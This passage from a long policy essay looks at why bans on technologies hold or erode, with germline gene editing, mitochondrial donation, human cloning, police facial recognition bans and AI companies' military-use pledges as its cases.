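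That odd wording prevents trials from starting by default. An American drug trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, so if Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review these applications, the trials could have gone ahead. Privately funded trials are blocked too, because a trial without the FDA's permission is illegal whoever pays for it.

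The rider lapses if Congress leaves it out, which nearly happened in 2019. On 23 May, a House subcommittee approved a draft bill without it. Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Sanford Bishop, said he had left it out to start a discussion that had not taken place since Congress first adopted it. On 4 June, the full committee restored it by voice vote. Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, accepted the rider but complained that Congress had originally added it without debate and that it denied every application regardless of merit. Bishop came to see it as a safeguard until the committees that make health policy took up the question, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*. Congress has still not replaced it with a permanent law.

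A lapse would have let the FDA consider applications again, but would not have required it to approve any.

According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, the scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists who challenged the rider in 2019 were mostly interested in *three-person IVF* rather than gene editing. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. If a woman's mitochondria carry a harmful mutation, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the rider covers the procedure.

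Three-person IVF is therefore a useful comparison, because it offered a real benefit to a small group whom embryo testing often cannot help. Gráinne Gorman and colleagues at Newcastle University estimated in 2015 that women in the United States at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease have about 780 births a year. The British Parliament legalised the procedure that year, and doctors in Newcastle have since reported eight births. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, evaded the American rule by transferring an embryo in Mexico, and the baby was born in 2016. A benefit to a few hundred families a year was enough to produce an exception in Britain. In the United States it led to evasion and lobbying, but the rider survived.

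The rider still has active supporters. In a summary, the majority on the House Appropriations Committee lists "retaining the gene editing provision" among the ways the fiscal 2027 bill supports the Trump administration. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), lawyers who specialise in the FDA, report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House passed the bill on 4 June 2026. They suggest that the rider, section 734, may be a step towards tighter limits, but they don't mention that Congress has renewed much the same clause for a decade. It has probably affected few of their clients.

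The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill in November. Until Congress agrees on a final text, a stopgap law keeps the rider in force. That law expires on 11 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and its money comes with the same conditions as the fiscal 2026 budget, according to the committee's summary.

### What editing adds to embryo testing

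Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a member of the House committee, argued against the rider from personal experience in 2019. She has survived breast cancer and carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of it. She said it was too late for gene editing to help her three children, but if one of them had inherited the mutation, scientists might one day edit it out of her grandchildren's DNA.

Her grandchildren probably wouldn't need editing. A parent with one copy of such a mutation passes it to half of their embryos on average. If a couple make five embryos, the chance that at least one lacks the mutation is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Implanting that embryo removes the mutation from that branch of the family, just as editing would.

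The odds depend on how many faulty copies of the gene each parent carries and on whether the disease is *recessive* or *dominant*. A recessive disease appears only in someone with two faulty copies, while one is enough to cause a dominant disease.

| Parents | Share of embryos unaffected | Chance of at least one unaffected embryo in five |
|---|---|---|
| Both are healthy carriers of the same recessive disease | 3 in 4 | 99.9% |
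| One has a single copy of a dominant mutation | 1 in 2 | 97% |
| Each has a single copy of the same dominant mutation | 1 in 4 | 76% |
| Both have the same recessive disease | None | 0% |
| One has two copies of a dominant mutation | None | 0% |

These figures slightly overstate the success of embryo testing, because many healthy embryos never become babies and older women often produce fewer than five. Suppose each embryo has a 40% chance of leading to a birth if a clinic implants it. A couple with five embryos, each with a 50% chance of being affected, then have a 67% chance of a healthy baby from one round of IVF. If doctors could repair every affected embryo without harming it, the chance would rise to 92%. A second round of ordinary IVF and testing, without any repair, would raise it to 89%.

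For a couple like this, perfect editing is worth about as much as avoiding a second round of IVF. Another round is uncomfortable and commonly costs $15,000 or more in the United States, but few couples would accept an illegal and possibly dangerous procedure to avoid it.

Testing cannot help the couples in the last two rows, but there are very few of them. If a recessive disease affects 1 person in 2,500 and people choose partners without regard to it, both partners will have the disease in about 1 couple in 6.25 million. A country with 50 million couples would have about eight such couples. About 1 in 365 Black Americans is born with sickle cell disease, and the same calculation gives 1 couple in 133,000.

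The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because people don't pair at random. Deaf people often marry other deaf people, and patients with the same illness meet through clinics and support groups. Better treatment is also likely to raise the numbers by allowing more people with severe inherited diseases to live long enough to have children, and somatic editing should add to this. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, a large country would have only dozens or hundreds of couples with a given disease.

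The Center for Genetics and Society argues that people at risk of passing on a genetic disease already have ways to avoid it. But the few couples with little or no chance of an unaffected child of their own can avoid it only by using a donor's egg or sperm, or by adopting. Editing would offer them a healthy child related to both of them, and people already spend a great deal on IVF to have a genetically related child. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the report of an international commission, recommended confining any first use to such couples, and only for serious single-gene diseases. This narrow exception to the ban would remove most of the medical case for breaking it.

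These sums cover only single-gene diseases and leave out parents who might want to lower a child's risk of common illnesses or improve other traits. Many more people might want that, but so far no clinic has been able to offer it by editing.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced on YouTube that twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, had been born after he edited their DNA when they were embryos. A third edited child was born later to another couple.

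The editing targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The father had HIV and the mother did not. Clinics can prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, and He Jiankui's team did this, so the girls did not need the editing to be born without the virus. The editing was supposed to protect them from catching HIV later in life, which most people can avoid in much simpler ways. In one twin it apparently left one of the two copies of the gene intact, so she probably gained little or no resistance. Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) lists the lack of medical need among the first issues scientists and the public raised.

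The parents probably joined the experiment partly to get IVF, which they could not easily get elsewhere because Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics. They may have cared much more about having a baby than about having its genes edited.

At the time, Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they set no specific charge or sentence (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Researchers who broke such rules could often expect only a warning or a notice of criticism. Ethics review should have stopped the project, but official investigators later concluded that He Jiankui had forged the approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not make them public.

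The violation condition, *V* > *pF* + *S*, describes He Jiankui's position well. The official penalty, *F*, was close to nothing, and he had reason to think that nobody would stop him. His gain, *V*, had little to do with the children's health. The historian Matthew Cobb told the Science History Institute that He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize and general applause. Scientists around the world condemned him instead, so he evidently misjudged *S*, the harm to his reputation.

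He misjudged the penalty too. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Since no law made germline editing itself a crime, the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally.

The Chinese government then filled the gap by adding an article on human genes and embryos to the Civil Code in May 2020. In December, it made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Ethical guidelines issued in July 2024 call any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but say the government could consider it once scientists have solved the safety and effectiveness problems and there is broad social agreement. Zou and colleagues find the new guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policies.

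The experiment is a problem for advocates of bans because a single ambitious scientist broke this one when the medical benefit was close to zero. It is also a problem for critics, since usefulness to patients was a poor guide to who would be tempted to break the ban. By the reasoning about quiet periods, a ban's failure when the technology offers so little benefit is strong evidence that the ban is weak, and China's guidelines were weak. But thousands of laboratories had the necessary tools and only one is known to have made a baby with them, so the wider ban held in the sense that known violations were rare.

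Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The prison sentence may have deterred others, but they also had less to gain, since someone had already been the first to make an edited baby and had been disgraced for it.

The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov offered a better test of premise 1. In 2019 he sought permission to edit embryos for couples in which both partners had the same inherited form of deafness. Such couples are among the few whom embryo testing cannot help, so his medical purpose was real, if debatable. Zou and colleagues report that the Russian authorities did not approve the plan and that Rebrikov has not gone ahead. Some couples might have hesitated anyway, because deaf children can live well and many can use cochlear implants.

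### Why nobody has cloned a person

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and governments acted on cloning within months. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning in March. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that forbids creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead.

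In November 2001 the High Court ruled that Britain's 1990 act on embryos covered only those made by fertilisation, which excluded clones. Parliament passed a specific ban within three weeks. It could act unusually fast because no British industry or group of patients stood to lose from the ban.

The United Nations had more trouble. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning people in 2001, and hardly any country defended the practice. The United States and others insisted that the treaty should also ban the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed because they hoped it would lead to medical treatments. After more than three years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Governments agreed about the part of cloning that seemed useless and could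 not agree about the part that seemed valuable, much as the critics' argument would predict. (Moral disagreement about the status of embryos also mattered.)

Many technologists thought human cloning was certain to happen. Karpf, a scholar of political communication who has read the back issues of WIRED magazine, describes its coverage between 1997 and 2002. The March 1998 cover showed an imaginary girl who said she was a clone born in 1999. In the same issue, the physicist Richard Seed said "there's no way you can stop science". A cover story in February 2001 predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. It quoted the president of Infigen, a company with a claim to a patent used in animal cloning, who thought somebody had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen closed in 2003 after losing a patent dispute.

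The forecasters reasoned that somebody would supply cloning because some people wanted it. Demand was small, but it came from people who could pay, such as the wealthy father in the 2001 article who hoped to clone his dead son.

Karpf thinks the forecasters misunderstood how scientists work. A secret cloning project would need a team to deceive its university and its ethics board, and every member would risk their career. Success was also unlikely, since it took 277 attempts to make Dolly. Private investors rarely pay for research when nobody knows whether it can succeed, so the loss of public money mattered a lot. Karpf concludes that governments can steer science and that technologists call a technology inevitable to avoid having to defend it.

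Much of this is persuasive, but He Jiankui did roughly what Karpf considers unrealistic. He led a team, evaded ethics review and kept the pregnancies secret. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and already worked, though imperfectly, in human embryos, while cloning was still extremely unreliable. Funding rules and the risk to their careers may deter scientists mainly when success is unlikely.

The lack of human clones is therefore due more to the danger of cloning than to the law. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, so the first step is possible, but the later steps often go wrong in animals. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. They had placed 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 females and got two healthy babies. Two other babies, cloned from adult cells, soon died. A doctor who tried this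 with women could expect many miscarriages and perhaps dead or disabled children. The doctor would also face public outrage and possibly prosecution, even in a country with no specific ban on cloning.

The taboo is hard to separate from the danger, but pet cloning gives some idea of what would happen without either a ban or a strong taboo. Companies legally clone dogs for about $50,000 each and find customers, even though a clone may not behave like the original. Some bereaved parents would probably want to clone the child they lost, and some people who cannot produce eggs or sperm would probably want to have a child by cloning. But most of the second group would be better served by a donor, or by eggs and sperm grown from their own cells if scientists learn to make them. If cloning became as safe as IVF, the bans would probably have to deter a few determined customers, but there would still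 be no large industry or group of patients with a reason to seek repeal.

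## What happens to the germline editing ban as embryo editing improves

Germline editing could become much more useful in two ways. Doctors could learn to safely repair a single faulty gene, which would help the few couples whom embryo testing cannot help. Or they could learn to change many DNA variants that each have a small effect in the same embryo, which would give almost every prospective parent something to gain. Laboratories made real progress on repairing single genes in 2026, but researchers have only calculated the benefits of editing many variants.

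### Editing one gene

CRISPR-Cas9, the tool He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to join the ends. Early human embryos are bad at this, and in past experiments up to half of their cells ended up with damaged, missing or extra chromosomes. *Base editing* nicks only one strand and changes one DNA letter into another. Li, Liu and colleagues had already tried it on abnormal embryos with an extra set of chromosomes in *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (2017).

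In June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported a more thorough test in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. Working in Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, they compared the two tools at the same places in the genome of normal one-cell embryos. They disabled PCSK9, a gene that raises cholesterol, and edited HBG1 and HBG2 so that the body would keep making a fetal form of haemoglobin that eases sickle cell disease. The experiment built on somatic editing, a precursor to embryo editing. The team chose these genes because other researchers had studied them for somatic editing, and used guide molecules (which lead the editor to its target) already tested in ordinary cells.

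The team found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the targeted sites in 23 cells from embryos treated with CRISPR. Both targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 base-edited cells. The base editing was also fairly efficient. Among 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had it in neither. About a third of the embryos that received the editor as a protein developed normally for several days. When the team instead injected RNA instructions for making the protein, all 19 embryos stopped growing within the first few cell divisions.

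The editor also changed DNA at unintended sites. With the HBG guide, it edited 11 of 14 suspected sites, one of them almost as often as the intended site. With the PCSK9 guide, it made only one unintended edit among 146 sites, at a rate below 1%. Choosing guides carefully may therefore solve much of this problem.

*Mosaicism*, in which an embryo's cells differ in their DNA, will be harder to solve. Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check for it were mosaic. A one-cell embryo copies its DNA before it divides, so by the time of the injection the editor had to change four copies of PCSK9 instead of two. A clinic could easily miss mosaicism, because it tests cells from the embryo's outer layer, which becomes the placenta, while the child grows from the inner cells. Jerabek and colleagues think editing will have to take place about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the embryo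 copies its DNA.

*Nature* published the study in September, with less reassuring results. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, base editing sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, though much less often than CRISPR. In some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended edit, but Egli said that nobody could yet use the method safely to have a child.

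Germline editing is not yet much more useful to parents than it was in 2018, but people now have better reason to expect that it will be. Alexis Komor, a chemist who helped to invent base editing and was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). Komor also said that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). But no American law forbids such research with private money, and the team did not implant any of the embryos.

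Biologists also have reason to improve the method for studying embryos, whether or not anyone uses it to have edited children. Later in June, a Cambridge team's *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* used base editing to switch off a gene and find out what it does in the first week of life. Jerabek said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the Columbia work was also meant to explain how embryos repair their DNA.

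Laboratory work of this kind can show that an edited embryo looks healthy, but not that it would grow into a healthy adult. Stanford law professor Hank Greely told KTVU that scientists should first want to see many healthy monkeys born this way (*Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). After that, the only remaining test is a human pregnancy. The bans forbid this, which is partly why the procedure remains unproven.

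### Editing many variants at once

Most common diseases depend on thousands of variants, so repairing one gene rarely does much to prevent them. In *Nature* in January 2025, Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell, Loic Yengo and Julian Savulescu calculated what would happen if doctors could edit about ten well-chosen variants for each disease.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after about ten edits |
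|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

These figures come from a standard model in genetics. Each person has a total susceptibility to a disease, made up of many small influences, and the totals in a population form a bell curve. People whose total exceeds a threshold become ill. If 6% of people get coronary artery disease, the threshold is about 1.55 standard deviations above the average. Ten edits that each lowered susceptibility by 0.15 standard deviations would put the average for edited embryos about 3.05 standard deviations below the threshold, and about 0.1% of the resulting people would still exceed it and become ill. Editing would reduce the risk of depression less because even its most important known variants have small effects.

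The model assumes that geneticists know exactly which variants cause disease. Usually they know only that the cause lies somewhere in a stretch of DNA whose variants people tend to inherit together, and editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. The model also assumes that the variants' effects simply add up, even in a person with a combination of protective variants that almost nobody has ever had. In a commentary in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing to prevent disease unsafe and unproven.

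A variant that protects against one disease may also make another more likely. One version of the gene TYK2 protects against several autoimmune diseases, but people with two copies of it are more vulnerable to tuberculosis. Visscher and his co-authors discuss this problem and warn that editing could widen inequalities in health. They expect the technique to become feasible within about three decades.

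The Columbia results suggest that embryo editing is still far from making ten edits reliably in the same cell. If each edit independently reached both copies of its gene in 61% of cells, all ten would succeed in only 0.7% of cells (0.61¹⁰). To get all ten into 90% of cells, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Each edit would also need its own guide, and each guide could cause its own unintended edits.

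Even if the predictions are right, parents would compare editing with embryo testing. If a test captures 10% of the variation in susceptibility to coronary artery disease, implanting the best of five embryos lowers the risk from 6% to between 3% and 4%. Editing would then lower it by about three more percentage points, for a disease that usually appears after age 50 and that drugs can help prevent. Doctors are already testing a somatic treatment that edits PCSK9 in adults. The case for editing embryos would be much stronger if one procedure could protect against several diseases.

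### Companies that expect the ban to change

Investors are backing embryo editing before a safe method exists. Undark (2026) describes three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that want to edit embryos for pregnancies. In June 2025 Bootstrap Bio was raising money to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

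The San Francisco startup Preventive has raised about $30 million. Inshorts' *Biotech startup Preventive pushes boundary of embryo gene editing* names among its backers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company has promised to publish all its findings and to hold no clinical trials until it has proved the method safe, according to Business Standard (2025). But Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* says it is also preparing for the possibility of implanting embryos, and it has reportedly looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. Baylis and colleagues found that the Emirates was one of five countries that prohibited germline editing with possible exceptions.

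Manhattan Genomics was the first company to announce that it wanted to make edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* reports that the company planned to start with mice, then move on to primates, human cells and finally human embryos, to produce enough evidence to persuade American regulators.

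The company closed in March 2026, which Tie blamed on a conflict between the founders. The other founder, Eriona Hysolli, told WIRED that they had disagreed over a separate Cayman Islands entity with the same name, which Tie controlled. In Hysolli's view, it undermined the company's openness (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*).

Tie immediately started a new company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company aims to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Kleeman's (2026) profile, *‘There is no way to stop this'*, takes its title from Tie's view of the technology.

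Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein's” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also pointed to state "right to try" laws as a legal route to gene editing and mitochondrial replacement, which might offer a way around the federal rules. Most of these laws let a patient with a life-threatening illness take a drug that has passed a first safety trial but that the FDA has not approved. Embryo editing has passed no such trial, and the budget rider prevents the FDA from accepting one. It is also unclear who the patient would be. Newer laws in some states cover treatments designed around one person's genes and do not require a trial, but a federal prohibition normally overrides a state law. The plan will probably fail in court, though a company could use a long lawsuit to win publicity and allies.

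None of these companies has a product to sell, and a few tens of millions of dollars is a small sum in biotechnology. The embryo-testing industry may matter more, because it already has customers. Three of the scientists on the Columbia study worked for Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos for IVF clinics. Karlík (2026) reports that another testing company, Nucleus Genomics, will pay for Egli's next work because the federal government is barred from funding research on human embryos. The funding ban has left embryo editing research partly dependent on companies that could profit from it.

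### A call for ten more years

In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on germline editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They want it to last at least another ten years, and until there are strong legal and ethical rules and society has reached a consensus.

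Their first reason is that germline editing meets no medical need, since most couples at risk can use embryo testing. They justify the ban with the same point that the critics use to explain why it has been easy to keep. The argument is sound today, but it would not hold for any disease that editing could prevent and testing could not.

Their second reason, that nobody has shown editing to be safe, would weaken too, because much of the research that makes editing more useful also makes it safer. Their third reason is about ethics and government, including the danger of eugenics and of greater inequality. Better editing would not resolve these objections and might strengthen them. If only the rich could protect their children from heart disease and diabetes, more effective protection would make the inequality worse. It is unclear from the call how many of its supporters would still want a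 moratorium for this third reason alone.

The companies in the Alliance also have commercial reasons to support the ban. They sell somatic treatments, and a scandal over an edited baby could frighten investors and regulators away from gene editing. In the longer run, germline editing would compete with their treatments, because a child born without sickle cell disease never needs a treatment for it. Canadian dairy farmers had a similar reason to support the ban on margarine. But somatic treatment also creates some demand for germline editing. As KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out, a patient whose blood cells have been repaired can still pass on the mutation.

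### The British exception for mitochondrial disease

Mitochondrial donation, or three-person IVF, is the closest precedent for relaxing the germline editing ban. British law prohibits clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA. When Parliament revised that law in 2008, it gave ministers the power to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Scientists in Newcastle were developing the technique at the time, and patients' groups campaigned for it. After several safety reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the exception in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

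The government made the change easier to accept by adopting a working definition of "genetic modification" that covered only DNA in the nucleus. This excluded mitochondrial donation, which the government agreed altered the germline.

The exception has stayed narrow. The HFEA must approve each patient separately, and the Newcastle doctors did not report their first eight babies until July 2025. All were healthy or had problems that the doctors did not link to the procedure, and any faulty mitochondria were at levels thought too low to cause disease. Australia legalised the procedure in 2022, initially for research and a clinical trial. More than a decade after the vote, Britain still bans editing the nuclear DNA of an embryo intended for pregnancy.

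This is only weak evidence against the fear that one exception soon leads to many, because until recently nobody had a method of nuclear editing worth permitting. In countries with looser rules, the procedure did spread beyond its original purpose. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have used it for women who have no mitochondrial disease but have had trouble conceiving, a far larger group of potential customers.

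The United States still blocks the procedure, although its benefits to a small group of families are now much clearer than when Congress first adopted the rider. British and American families had the same medical need, but Britain had a specialist regulator that could supervise an exception and a government willing to give Parliament a separate vote on it, while the American rule is part of a large budget bill.

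### Three scenarios

**Rare disease.** Suppose first that doctors can repair a single gene about as safely as they now perform IVF, but can do little more. Couples who cannot have a child together without passing on a genetic disease would gain the most. If 300 such couples a year each paid $100,000, clinics would take in $30 million, too little to finance a serious lobby. Pressure to lift the ban would have to come from patients and their doctors, as it did in Newcastle.

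Britain would probably be the first country to narrow its ban, by approving germline editing case by case. It would need a new act, since the power that Parliament created in 2008 covers only mitochondrial disease. China could follow, because its 2024 guidelines already leave room for clinical use. Members of the Oviedo Convention would find it harder to narrow their bans. In the United States the rider would probably survive for years, because the prospect of a similar benefit to a similar number of families has not led Congress to drop it. Americans who could afford it would go abroad for treatment. Most other countries would keep their bans, mainly because too few of their citizens would want them changed.

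If doctors could safely edit many variants at once to prevent common diseases, far more people would have a reason to care about the ban. Almost 100,000 babies a year are born through IVF in the United States. If a quarter of their parents paid $10,000 for editing, the market would be worth about $250 million a year, not counting people who would take up IVF just to get editing. A company that expected to win a large share of that market for many years could easily justify an expensive campaign against the rider, and it would need to keep the rider out of only one annual budget. Most Americans in Pew's survey already approved of editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease.

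People would probably evade the ban before governments repealed it. A clinic in one permissive country could serve parents from everywhere, and their own governments would struggle to respond. An edit that copies a natural variant looks inherited unless somebody compares the child's DNA with that of both parents, and few prosecutors would want to punish a couple for having a healthy baby abroad. Wealthy people might not wait for good evidence of safety. *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Columbia study, reports that Greely worries the study will inspire some of them to try base editing.

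Once thousands of apparently healthy edited children existed, rich countries that still had bans would probably replace them with lists of approved edits over one or two decades. Governments that pay for health care might then offer the procedure to everyone, which would partly answer the objection about inequality. Countries where the objection is religious, or where memories of eugenics are strong, would keep their bans longest. Germany has a criminal ban and a history of eugenics, and its nuclear phase-out suggests that it will sometimes give up a lot for a principle.

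Editing offers less to parents who want a more intelligent child. In a 2018 study of 1.1 million people, James Lee and colleagues found that each copy of a typical variant linked to education was associated with about 1.7 more weeks of schooling. Ten such edits, each changing one copy, would add about 17 weeks if the variants caused the whole difference. The gain would probably be smaller, because part of the link reflects the homes that educated parents provide. A substantial effect would take hundreds of edits, so enhancement is likely to be the last use of embryo editing to become practical.

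The ban on editing for intelligence is also the most likely to survive. Few Americans in the Pew survey approved of such editing. Much of the benefit to one child would also be a loss to others, since a child who gets a place at a top college takes it from another child. Parents would therefore be in much the same position as the two states in the prisoner's dilemma, and many who wanted to edit their own child might still vote for a ban. Most governments would probably keep the ban, and a minority of rich parents would evade it.

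Regulators would have trouble deciding what counted as enhancement. An edit that lowers the risk of depression might also make a healthy person more cheerful, and one that prevents obesity would also change how a child looks. Clinics would have a strong incentive to describe the edits they sold as prevention, so a ban on enhancement is more likely to fail through a growing list of exceptions than through an open vote to allow it.

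A serious injury to one of the first edited children could delay all three scenarios. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an authorised American trial of somatic gene therapy, and the field took about a decade to recover. If an unlicensed clinic abroad harmed a baby, politicians would be even less willing to relax the rules, including for couples whom embryo testing cannot help.

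## Restrictions on AI

Embryo editing may take decades to become useful enough to test the ban on it. AI has improved much faster, and it has already become valuable enough to test some restrictions that lawmakers and companies adopted when it worked poorly.

### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software matches a face in a photograph or video to a name. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using it, according to Mehrotra's *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Studies had found that the software was worse at identifying Black people, and the Black Lives Matter protests strengthened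 the campaign for bans.

Crime then rose. New Orleans police recorded 67% more homicides over two years than over the previous two, and their chief asked the city council to repeal its ban. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) describes similar pressure in other cities. No city passed a new ban in 2022 or 2023, and several existing restrictions were weakened or repealed.

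| Place | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Ban on use by local police, 2021 | Legislators replaced it with rules on accuracy and use in 2022 |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, 2020 | The council allowed use in violent crime cases in 2022, by 4 votes to 2 |
| Vermont | Near-total ban on police use | Legislators added an exception for child sex crimes in 2021 |
| California | Ban on use with police body cameras, 2019 | It lapsed at the start of 2023 |
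| San Francisco | Ban on use by city departments, 2019 | Police evaded it, and voters loosened the rules on surveillance in 2024 |

Higher crime made the software more valuable to the police without making it less intrusive, so these cases support premise 1. But the software had also become more accurate, which weakened one of the main objections to it. Virginia's new law reflects both changes. It requires at least 98% accuracy in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups, and still forbids real-time surveillance. Lobbying also mattered. The companies that make the software had little say when Virginia passed its ban, but their lobbyists were prepared a year later. Lashrecse Aird, the former legislator who had led the campaign for the ban, said the companies wanted a model law for defeating bans in other states.

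As with the other civilian bans, these are also the cases that made news.

San Francisco police officers evaded the city's ban on facial recognition by asking other police forces to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports at least five such requests, citing a Washington Post investigation that found the same practice in Austin. The San Francisco police later admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. That is very few for a large city over about five years, but the former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, described a method that is harder to count, in which officers send a "be on the lookout" flyer to other departments and someone there runs the photograph through facial recognition (Kennedy, 2024).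 The Markup (2021) had already examined 17 bans and reported that police thought they could keep using the technology despite them.

### Live recognition, and cities that changed their minds

Live facial recognition identifies people as they walk past a camera and can follow them across a city. Police in Tampa tried it in 2001, and their own records showed that it never identified anyone in their database. For the next two decades, American cities almost entirely avoided it, even as the software improved. Chicago and Detroit bought similar systems but never switched them on, because they realised how strongly the public would object. Stanley (2026) gives this history in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the technology. The history counts against premise 1, since most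 police forces held back from using an increasingly useful tool that federal law did not specifically forbid.

New Orleans became the exception through a private organisation. The city's rules allow some facial recognition in investigations but not as a surveillance tool. In 2022 Project NOLA, a former police officer's non-profit, added live facial recognition to its network of cameras on private property and sent alerts to police officers. About 200 of its cameras now check passers-by against a list of about 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might be illegal, though she considers the technology valuable.

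A council member proposed an ordinance to allow the arrangement but withdrew it that August, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports. Emails that an activist obtained suggest that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. The police department dismissed complaints about this, arguing that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. People who can get around a rule so easily have less reason to fight for its repeal, as with India's ban on sex selection.

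Other cities have recently become stricter. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police told a public meeting that they were using facial recognition technology (FRT) without any internal procedures, and the next day they announced a moratorium. WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026) quotes Bree Spencer, a member of the commission that oversees the police, as saying she would side with the community "even if FRT was the best thing ever".

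San Diego went further and gave up a system its police were already using. In November 2026 the city council voted unanimously to stop using Flock's automated licence plate readers. Only five months earlier, a majority had voted to keep them, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a local news report that a campaign group republished. The cameras had not become less useful in the meantime, and *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) attributes the change to growing concern about privacy and abuse by law enforcement.

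Premise 1 can explain part of this. Murder fell sharply across the United States between 2022 and 2025, so voters may feel less need for the cameras than they did when New Orleans relaxed its ban. If so, these restrictions will be harder to keep when crime rises again.

### Companies that banned military uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare" purposes. It then deleted those words, saying it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity, but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or injure people. By the end of the year, it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

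Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives explained the decision by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

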